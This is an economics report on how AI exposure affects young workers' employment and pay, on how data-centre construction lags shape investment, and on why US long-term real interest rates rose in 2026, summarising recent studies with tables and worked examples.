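Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% in a large sample of US firms, while their employment in less exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and pay has hardly changed. These findings come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs the payrolls of firms with over 26 million US workers.

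Their main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that used ADP throughout the period. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using estimates of how much of each occupation's work language models could do or speed up. Employment of young workers fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three. It was therefore 19% lower in the exposed jobs than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

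Employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the employment figures every month. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported that in July 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th straight month of year-over-year decline. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment fell by 2.1% in exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed, so the gap may be spreading to slightly older workers.

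But AI exposure doesn't explain everything that has happened to young workers. The dashboard's October 2026 edition reports that over the past year, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed jobs and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed jobs and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed.

### Pay in exposed jobs and the pay of graduates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that real base pay grew at about the same rate in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But a fall in pay may not show up in the average, because if firms stop hiring beginners, the young workers who remain have more experience and higher pay, which raises the average.

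They therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but it did so for older workers too. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs, so some changes in pay could be missing from the data.

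*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores college majors' exposure to AI by the jobs their graduates used to take, then tracks graduates' employment and earnings at fixed times after graduation. The September 2026 version reports that initial earnings fell by 13% for graduates with the most exposed majors, and their employment rate fell by five percentage points. A shift to lower-paying sectors explains part of the fall in earnings.

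These results can both be right. Suppose an exposed job pays $70,000 and the alternative pays $45,000. If the share of graduates who get the exposed job drops from 80% to 60%, their average pay falls from $65,000 to $60,000, or about 8%, even though neither job pays less. This fall would appear in data that track pay by field of study, but not in data that track pay by occupation. So the claim that wages lag depends partly on whose wages we measure.

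### Studies that find little or no effect

The most detailed evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, customer support and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard could then compare people who used AI chatbots with people in the same occupation who didn't.

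Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction, and they found no effect even among daily users. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Some users moved into better-paid occupations. Their earnings grew by 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average for all users.

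These records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the effects of more capable AI in 2025 and 2026. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that was the same for both groups, although Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think such effects were small.

In the US, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab have published a series of updates based on the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the lab's 2025 report, by Gimbel and colleagues, as further evidence that exposed jobs have not seen widespread declines. Their payroll study finds the same for workers of all ages together. The disagreement is about young workers. The household survey includes few people of a given age in a given occupation, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with it, the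 results were very noisy.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided some of this noise by looking at all recent graduates together. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump in the summer of 2026, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The same was true when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. A graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed, so this finding is compatible with the fall in earnings that Orr and colleagues report.

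A larger government survey, the American Community Survey, allows a more direct check. In the ADP sample, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a gap of over 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did better than unexposed ones in the survey. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey. Even so, it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole economy.

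### Interest rates and other explanations

The Federal Reserve raised short-term interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026), and ChatGPT came out during that period. Higher borrowing costs make firms invest and hire less, and technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Many jobs at those companies are highly exposed to AI, so a fall in hiring there could look like an effect of AI.

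In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet consider this the most plausible explanation. They argue that employment in exposed jobs began to worsen months before ChatGPT's release. They also found that job postings in exposed occupations fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, according to The Economist.

A fall in hiring at all ages could still hurt mainly the young. Suppose firms in some occupation hire 20% fewer people of every age. Within four years, almost all their 22- to 25-year-old workers will have been hired since the cut, so there will be about 20% fewer of them. Most of the 45-year-olds were hired before the cut, so their number will hardly change. Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm, likewise blamed young workers' difficulties on a job market with little hiring and little firing, according to Fortune (2026).

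Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could have this effect, but their records suggest it isn't the only cause. Firms cut their hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep the size of that group steady, but did not do so for other workers. The gap also appears among jobs that don't require a degree, where young people start work at similar ages whether or not the job is exposed.

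To test the interest-rate explanation directly, they used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. They compared employment growth among young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity and other differences. This analysis uses firms that had been ADP clients since 2018.

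| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, but the adjustment is imperfect. The estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. They also don't distinguish between young and old workers.

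Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because people with degrees make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

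The timing gives some support to both sides. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, but that gain was gone by November 2022. A return to normal explains the decline up to then, but not the further 17-point fall since. The gap also kept growing after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

A stricter test compares more and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates make a firm cut all its hiring by a tenth, both groups are affected equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline became significant on this test only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

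Their latest revision emphasises the simpler 19% figure instead, because it requires no modelling choices. They also report that improving the data changed the stricter test's results more than the simple ones. But the 19% figure doesn't adjust for changes within firms, so it includes the decline of 2022 and 2023 that they had partly attributed to other causes.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records that cover far more employers but don't identify occupations, so he compared industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. He estimated that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but the rest isn't necessarily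 due to AI.

### Work that AI already does, or work that employers expect it to do

The fall in junior hiring is a leading signal only if firms are hiring less because of what they expect AI to do later, rather than because AI already does the work.

Some evidence points to present use of AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to measure whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to AI or work on them together with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation of this measure, but not in those where people mostly collaborate with AI. Young workers in exposed jobs also did worst in the states where people use Claude most. But expectations could produce the same pattern, because employers who look ahead would presumably worry first about the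 jobs and places in which AI is already spreading.

The Danish study gives less support to the idea that current AI use is reducing young people's employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's share of employment had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points overall, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Given the precision of their estimates and the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of the fall. They suggest that the rest might come from the wider economy or from employers who froze hiring in anticipation of AI, though they have no direct evidence of such freezes.

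American evidence on firms that use AI is less clear. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that fewer people were entering junior roles at these firms. They identified the firms from the skills in job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures the use of general tools such as chatbots.

Tucker found that hiring in industries exposed to AI dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out. Few firms could have handed junior employees' work to a chatbot within a few months, so this early drop must reflect either employers' expectations about AI or something unrelated to it. Expectations seem the less likely cause, since few employers can have had a firm view of AI's future that winter, and interest rates were rising quickly.

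When young people avoided driving wagons for fear that trucks would replace them, employers seem to have paid teamsters more. If young people were now avoiding jobs exposed to AI in the same way, starting pay in those jobs should be rising, but in general it isn't. Software development is a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference later shrank. It could also have arisen because firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners. Starting pay is better evidence of what workers expect than of what employers expect, since employers might cut hiring without raising pay.

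Layoffs should be more revealing, because employers that only expect automation have no reason yet to dismiss trained staff. In the ADP data, young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. This is consistent with employers anticipating automation, but also with employers already automating and shrinking their staff by not replacing people who leave. In California, a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, which would be a sign that automation is already happening.

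Surveys of employers show little sign of foresight either. When German tax advisers learned how much of their clerks' work computers could do, they did not change their hiring plans. A better test would compare jobs that AI can do equally well today but that take different amounts of training. If employers are looking ahead, they should cut hiring most in the jobs that are expensive to train for. Until someone finds such a pattern, the fall in junior hiring is better evidence of AI starting to replace some entry-level work than of employers expecting a transformation.

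### The US labour market in late 2026

In September 2026, the labour economist Guy Berger wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the year's recovery in the US labour market was regaining momentum after a pause of a few months. The November figures were weaker. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that hiring had stalled, payrolls had fallen slightly and unemployment was 4.0%. That rate is low by historical standards, and one small monthly fall in payrolls is well within the usual noise.

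Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a workforce of roughly 160 million.

Workers report many more job losses to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. If 3% of the whole workforce had lost a job to AI, that would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count.

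Neither number is reliable. The 3% represents fewer than 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go. Companies don't announce a reason for every layoff, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Both counts also leave out people firms never hired, and the payroll records suggest that most of the change has been in hiring.

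## How construction lags affect investment and interest rates

In July 2026, GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Its backlog had grown from 100 to 116 gigawatts (GW) in three months (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). For scale, Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, reports that the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, as much power as 313,000 typical American family homes.

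Construction lags are why Halperin thought interest rates could rise before the data centres are built. But companies must also commit money years ahead when construction is slow, which makes investment an earlier signal too.

### How long each part takes

Large chip orders seem to take one to two years. Wachter and Wachter cite Alphabet's first-quarter 2026 accounts, which disclosed agreements to supply several gigawatts' worth of its AI chips, with most of the revenue due in 2027. Buyers have little use for chips before they have the power to run them, so the factories might be able to deliver sooner than the agreements require.

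A data-centre building takes one to three years to construct, and the grid infrastructure to supply it can take five to 15 years, according to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026). Data centres also need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the power station and the user. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) gives an average wait of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

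In *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, the Chinese journalist 赵 attributes those averages to a survey in the second quarter of 2025 and puts the normal wait before the pandemic at 12 to 16 weeks. Waits have shown little sign of improving since the survey. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites an estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, Gordon (2026) thinks the shortage will probably last through 2030.

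Construction times vary most for new power stations. A gas plant can't open before its turbine arrives. Nuclear plants take much longer. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

| Part | Approximate wait | Latest order for opening at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1–2 years | Early 2029 to early 2030 |
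| Building | 1–3 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| Large transformer | 2.5–4 years | Early 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Early 2026 |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years | 2016 to early 2026 |
| Nuclear reactor, from licence | 11–12 years | 2019 or 2020 |

### Which part holds projects up

A developer can order all these parts at once, so the total delay is roughly the longest wait. If a site needs a new power line that takes seven years, finishing the building six months early does not let the site open sooner.

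For many projects the longest wait is for electricity. Mercer names electricity, ahead of land and chips, as the cause of delay at some sites. Gillett argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them, which would make the grid connection the main bottleneck. Developers who can't wait for a connection can generate power on site, but then they have to wait for turbines. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds local opposition and shortages of skilled labour to the list of problems.

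Wait times also depend on how much everyone wants to build. Delivery of electrical transformers used to take a few months and now takes years, because orders grew faster than manufacturing capacity. A sudden increase in wait times is therefore a sign that companies plan to build more than their suppliers expected. Waits for transformers could shorten again once new factories open, which should begin around 2028.

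### From a decision to a working data centre

Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, made construction lags central to a model of the business cycle. In many earlier models, equipment that a firm paid for in one period was ready to use in the next. Kydland and Prescott assumed instead that a project takes four quarters and that the firm pays 25% of the cost in each. Total investment in a quarter is then the sum of that quarter's payments on all projects started over the past year.

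AI projects can take much longer. Suppose that each takes four years and costs 100, and that companies have been starting one a year. In year 1 they become more optimistic and start two a year from then on. The table shows what happens if they spread each project's cost evenly, and if they pay 10 in each of the first three years and 70 in the last, when they buy the chips.

| Year | Projects started | Spending, if even | Spending, if mostly at the end | Projects opening |
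|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 125 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 150 | 120 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 175 | 130 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

After companies change their minds once, their spending rises for four years. If they buy chips last, most of the increase comes in year 4, and an observer could easily mistake it for new optimism. So spending leads capacity but can lag the decision to build by years.

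Real AI spending probably looks more like the second case. Gordon reports that US data-centre construction, excluding chips, was running at $75 billion a year in July 2026. Wachter and Wachter give a forecast of $755 billion for the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The two figures cover different companies and countries, but they suggest that buildings are a small share of the spending.

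### Orders as an early signal

Commitments reveal plans earlier than spending does. Wachter and Wachter report that, in Microsoft's accounts, leases signed but not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as the company's 2031 financial year. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub.

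But early signals can be unreliable when they cost little to send. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that Oncor, a Texas utility, had requests from data centres for 293 GW in September 2026, although the most its system had ever carried was 33.3 GW. It also reports that developers have built only 13% of the US generating capacity for which they requested grid connections between 2000 and 2020. A developer can apply in several places and build in one. Turbine orders cost more, so they are better evidence that a project will go ahead, and half-finished buildings are better still.

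A lack of orders can also be informative. If nobody had ordered power equipment for delivery in 2031, we could be fairly sure that new hardware would not greatly expand AI capacity that year. Better software could still get more work out of existing chips.

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' capital spending equaled 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025. Company forecasts imply 2.4% in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate 3.4% in 2027, which is still below Fradkin's 5% or 10%. Some of the spending pays for warehouses and offices, or goes abroad. Even so, investment has given a much clearer signal than interest rates, because investment began rising rapidly in 2024, whereas Halperin thought the rise in real rates since 2021 was probably due to AI only slightly or not at all.

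Building data centres also raises GDP before anyone uses them. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP over the year to the end of 2025, according to a forecasting firm that Wachter and Wachter cite. Somewhat faster growth during a build-out is therefore weak evidence that AI is making the rest of the economy more productive.

### Prices rise before output does

Until new capacity opens, companies that want more computing have to outbid each other for what exists. Suppose customers double their total spending on computing, but capacity grows by only 25%. The price of each unit then rises by 60%, since 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. AI companies' revenue doubles, although they provide only 25% more computing.

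The same thing happens to the companies' suppliers. Dunlop cites figures showing that demand for power-station transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and that transformer prices rose roughly 80% in five years. A utility that spent 80% more on transformers would therefore have received about as many as before. Households paid about 7% more for electricity in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, though data centres were only one possible reason.

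Revenue and investment figures in dollars can thus exaggerate how fast AI capacity is growing. Shortages can also raise inflation, and with it the yields on ordinary bonds. This is another reason to look for signs of AI in real interest rates.

### Paying before the revenue arrives

A company has to pay for a data centre before it earns anything from it. Oracle, for example, arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 for the following year's construction. If the economy is already near full employment, construction also needs electricians and steel that would otherwise be used elsewhere. Other companies can invest less, foreigners can lend, or households can consume less for a while. Interest rates rise until enough of them do so.

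The Ramsey rule gives a rough size for this effect. AI spending was set to rise by about 1.2% of GDP in 2026. Consumption is roughly two-thirds of GDP, so if the whole increase came out of consumption, households would consume nearly 2% less. If they expected to regain this over two years, their consumption would grow almost one percentage point a year faster than usual. With γ = 1, the two-year real interest rate would then be almost one percentage point higher, before any new data centre had opened. The actual effect should be smaller, because households don't bear the whole cost.

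This assumes that construction reduces household consumption most at the start. If people expect it to reduce their consumption more each year, as in the table of spending, they will save now for the years when they have less to consume. That would hold short-term rates down until construction peaked. The rise would instead appear in forward rates for the years when the data centres open and consumption recovers.

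### Why slow building moves the signal to longer bonds

For capacity to grow 30% a year, more construction must be under way the longer each project takes. If each project takes one year, the projects under way must add up to 30% of existing capacity. If each takes five years, they must add up to about 2.7 times existing capacity, because capacity will be about 3.7 times as large in five years (1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7). An economy that starts with a normal amount of construction can't reach that level immediately, so growth would probably accelerate over several years.

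This changes which bonds should react. In the earlier example, growth jumped from 2% to 30% after year 10. Suppose that it instead starts to rise after year 10 and takes another ten years to reach 30%, climbing at a steady pace. With impatience of 1% and γ = 1 as before, the real yields are:

| Bond | Sudden jump | Ten-year climb |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 15-year | 12.3% | 5.3% |
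| 20-year | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| 30-year | 21.7% | 17.0% |

The 30-year yield still gives a very strong signal, but most of the rise in the 15-year yield disappears. Low yields on shorter bonds are therefore weaker evidence against advanced AI than they seem. Investors might expect AI systems to match human workers by 2029 and still expect modest growth until the mid-2030s, because nobody can build enough data centres before then. This reasoning may not apply to extinction, which might not require a long build-out.

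### Why long delays make interest rates matter more

Suppose a project costs 100 at the start and, once open, earns 30 a year for five years. If it opens immediately and the first payment comes after a year, its income is worth about 130 today at an interest rate of 5%. If it opens later, every payment arrives later and is worth less today. The last column shows the interest rate at which the project breaks even.

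| Delay | Value at 5% | Value at 8% | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 120 | 15.2% |
| 2 years | 118 | 103 | 8.6% |
| 5 years | 102 | 82 | 5.2% |

Long construction lags make investment more sensitive to interest rates. Raising the rate from 5% to 8% reduces the value of the income by 8% for the project with no delay, 13% for the one with a two-year delay and 20% for the one with a five-year delay. The project with the five-year delay goes from a small profit to a loss of 18.

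The example exaggerates the effect for AI because it assumes the company pays the whole cost on the first day. If a company facing a five-year delay pays only 20 at the start and 80 when the data centre opens, a rise in interest rates from 5% to 8% reduces its profit, in today's money, from about 19 to about 7, so it would still go ahead. Buying chips late also avoids wasting them. Wachter and Wachter assume that servers and AI chips last four years, so chips that sit without power for two years would lose half their useful life.

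Higher interest rates mainly affect projects that haven't started. Once a company has paid for most of a data centre, it will usually finish it, because the remaining cost is small compared with the income the data centre is expected to earn. A rise in interest rates could therefore cut new starts immediately without showing up in total spending, which could keep growing for years because of projects already under way.

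Expectations of transformative AI could also make it harder to finance. If they pushed real interest rates up to 20%, the project with a two-year delay would have to earn 48 a year to break even, compared with about 26 at 5%. Companies would favour projects they could finish quickly, such as those at sites that already had power. This would slow the growth investors expected and so limit the rise in rates.

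### A boom that outlasts the optimism behind it

High interest rates during a build-out may be temporary. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), rates rise while companies build, but if the boom lasts long enough, they end up lower than they were at the start.

AI equipment in the model does work that people would otherwise do, so income shifts from workers, who spend everything they earn, to the owners of capital. The owners value wealth for its own sake, and the richer they are, the lower the return they will accept. In the long run the real interest rate is:

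r = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

Here ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value being wealthy.

This gives the economy two stable positions. When there is little capital, its owners require a higher return than AI equipment can provide, so nobody builds much of it. When there is a lot of capital, its owners are rich enough to accept a lower return, so they keep the equipment and replace it as it wears out. An economy that starts below the threshold between these positions would never cross it if investors had accurate beliefs.

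Excessive optimism can carry the economy past the threshold. Suppose investors overestimate the return on capital by an amount x. They bid up the price of capital, which makes it profitable to build more, and the interest rate rises because it equals the actual return plus x. As disappointing results come in, x shrinks. If capital passes the threshold while x is still large enough, the economy continues to the high-capital position without further optimism. If x shrinks too soon, the price of capital crashes and the extra equipment gradually wears out.

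Caballero illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example that isn't meant to match real data. Capital starts at 1.15 and has to reach a threshold of 1.28, after which it moves toward 1.53. His formula implies a long-run interest rate of 3.0% at the start and 2.6% at the end. Investors initially overestimate returns by five percentage points. The transition succeeds if they learn slowly and the error is still four points after five years, but fails if they learn quickly and the error has fallen to 0.8 points by then.

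Interest rates are hard to interpret in the model. High rates during the boom reflect what investors believe, even if the returns they expect never arrive. Rates then fall whether the boom succeeds or fails, so a fall doesn't show which has happened. The amount of capital is more informative because it keeps growing after a success and shrinks after a failure.

Wages in the model don't fall below their starting level in either case. They stay flat while companies deploy AI, because companies also add enough ordinary equipment to offset the competition from machines. Wages rise later, even though the labour share is lower. This outcome is much better for workers than the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, but it depends on Caballero's assumption that companies can deploy only a limited amount of AI.

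Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around AI releases, which Caballero cites as consistent with news of a future with more capital and lower rates. The fall doesn't fit easily with the boom, because investors in the model treat their current optimism as permanent. If they were as optimistic as in the example, they would expect high rates to last.

The model has no construction delay. Building faster costs more, but new equipment starts to arrive at once. A delay could make failure more or less likely. Investors would have to stay optimistic for longer before enough capacity opened, which raises the risk of failure. But companies would probably finish projects that were nearly complete when the optimism ended, so some capacity would still arrive after the crash. The outcome would then depend on how much capacity companies had committed to building, as well as how much was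 already running.

### What AI spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter's growth forecast depends on how much more productive AI must have become for the big technology companies' spending to break even.

They begin with the five companies' capital spending in 2022, which was $155 billion. If this just replaced equipment that wore out, and a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. Suppose this pays for an expansion to X times the original stock in the first year, and for replacing worn-out equipment in all four years:

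620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25X) = 2,452

This gives X ≈ 2.7. In the model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen 2.7-fold. Separate calculations give 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. By 2030, AI has added about 5% to GDP if there are no further jumps, 20% if there is one and 58% if there are two. After that, they put the chance of a jump at 4% a year, which they infer from share prices. A 4% chance each year that productivity rises by 169% gives their long-run growth forecast of about 7% a year.

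The increase of about half a percentage point in the risk-free rate depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. The table compares an economy without AI with one in which the AI sector accounts for nearly all output.

| Risk aversion | Rate without AI | Rate with AI dominant | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points |

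If risk aversion is 3 and the AI sector is held at its 2030 size, the increase is about 0.2 points with no further jumps, 0.4 with one and 0.5 with two. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make US government debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields. On these numbers, very large AI investment could have almost no effect on bond yields.

However, the investment part of Wachter and Wachter's model leaves out the effect of borrowing on interest rates. They assume that investors around the world will supply as much money as AI companies want at a fixed real return of 15%. They also assume that the companies aren't wasting their money, but acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or that each may be building for a market that only one of them can win.

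At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the equipment in Wachter and Wachter's three scenarios would need about 141, 380 and 1,020 GW of power soon after 2030, once companies had fully adjusted. Gillett cites a projection of 100 GW for all AI computing worldwide in 2030 if growth continues at its 2025 rate, and the highest demand ever recorded on the main Texas grid was 91 GW. Turbine deliveries already stretch to 2031, so the largest scenario looks out of reach that soon. Wachter and Wachter let companies close a third of the gap to full adjustment each year, but they leave modeling the lead times for equipment and power to future research.

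Long lead times also affect Wachter and Wachter's estimate of 2.7, which treats spending up to 2027 as a response to a jump in productivity that has already happened. But a company that needs more capacity in 2030 has to pay for some of it now. They accept that if part of the spending anticipates later breakthroughs, the jump so far must be smaller.

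## Why long-term real interest rates rose in 2026

In February 2026, when the US ten-year real interest rate was about 1.8%, Halperin said that a rise of one percentage point in long-term real rates would surprise and interest him. The ten-year rate has since risen by slightly more than that, to 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% four days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

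Chow and colleagues argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors start to expect transformative AI, and the 2026 rise roughly fits that prediction. But in the same months, technology companies and governments borrowed heavily, a war raised oil prices, and central banks raised short-term rates. Any of these could have pushed real rates up even if investors expected nothing unusual from AI.

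### How far real yields have risen

| Date | Ten-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Below zero | Below zero |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| February 2026 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 15 October 2026 (estimates) | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Latest | 2.95% (6 December) | 3.1% (23 November, estimate) |

The estimates subtract expected inflation of 2.2% from the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds. The gap between an ordinary bond's yield and a TIPS yield roughly measures the inflation investors expect. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) put that gap at 2.24% for 30-year bonds on 20 August, when the 30-year TIPS yield was 3.02%. For ten-year bonds, it was also about 2.2% in early December.

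Expected inflation has barely contributed to the rise in yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found in September that most of the increase in ten-year yields since 27 February was in real yields. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that 30-year real yields were near their highest in 18 years.

The ten-year real yield rose most in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so expectations about AI can explain little of the rise. Over the next three years, the ten-year yield hardly changed, but the 30-year yield rose by one percentage point.

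The 2026 rise had a different shape. In February, the two yields implied a real rate of about 3.0% for the last twenty of the next thirty years. The October estimates, before rounding, give:

(30 × 3.23 − 10 × 2.90) ÷ 20 = 3.4

So real rates for the next ten years rose by 1.1 percentage points, but rates for the following twenty rose by only about 0.4.

If investors had become certain that growth would take off, rates for the distant years should have risen the most. But under the ceiling calculated earlier, a 10% chance of transformation within ten years can raise a ten-year yield by at most 1.1 percentage points and a 30-year yield by at most 0.4, with little change in the implied rates for the years after the first ten. The actual rises were 1.1 and 0.6 points. The larger rise in ten-year yields therefore doesn't rule out that investors now see a modest chance of transformation by the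 mid-2030s.

Two-year bond yields are some evidence against the AI explanation. EconoTimes put the nominal two-year yield at 4.86% in early December, only 0.21 percentage points below the ten-year yield. An AI take-off that might come in 2030 or 2033 should raise ten-year yields without affecting two-year yields, unless households are already competing to accumulate capital, as in Maresca's 2025 model. The small gap makes a large AI effect on the ten-year yield unlikely, unless investors also expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates substantially after 2028.

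### Borrowing to build now and expecting to be rich later

AI can raise real interest rates because companies want money now to build data centres, or because people expect to be much richer later. The signal that Chow and colleagues describe comes only from the expectation of being richer.

A company that borrows to build a data centre only has to believe that customers will pay for the computing. Borrowing the same amount to build stadiums would have much the same effect on interest rates. A rise in rates caused by such borrowing is evidence that a few companies are confident enough to invest, which is already clear from their accounts.

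The main explanations for the 2026 rise make different predictions:

| Explanation | Rates that rise most | Term premium | Expected inflation | Household saving | Countries with little AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies borrow to build | Rates during construction, and yields on the long bonds they sell | Up | Little change | Up, because saving pays more | Up, through global bond markets |
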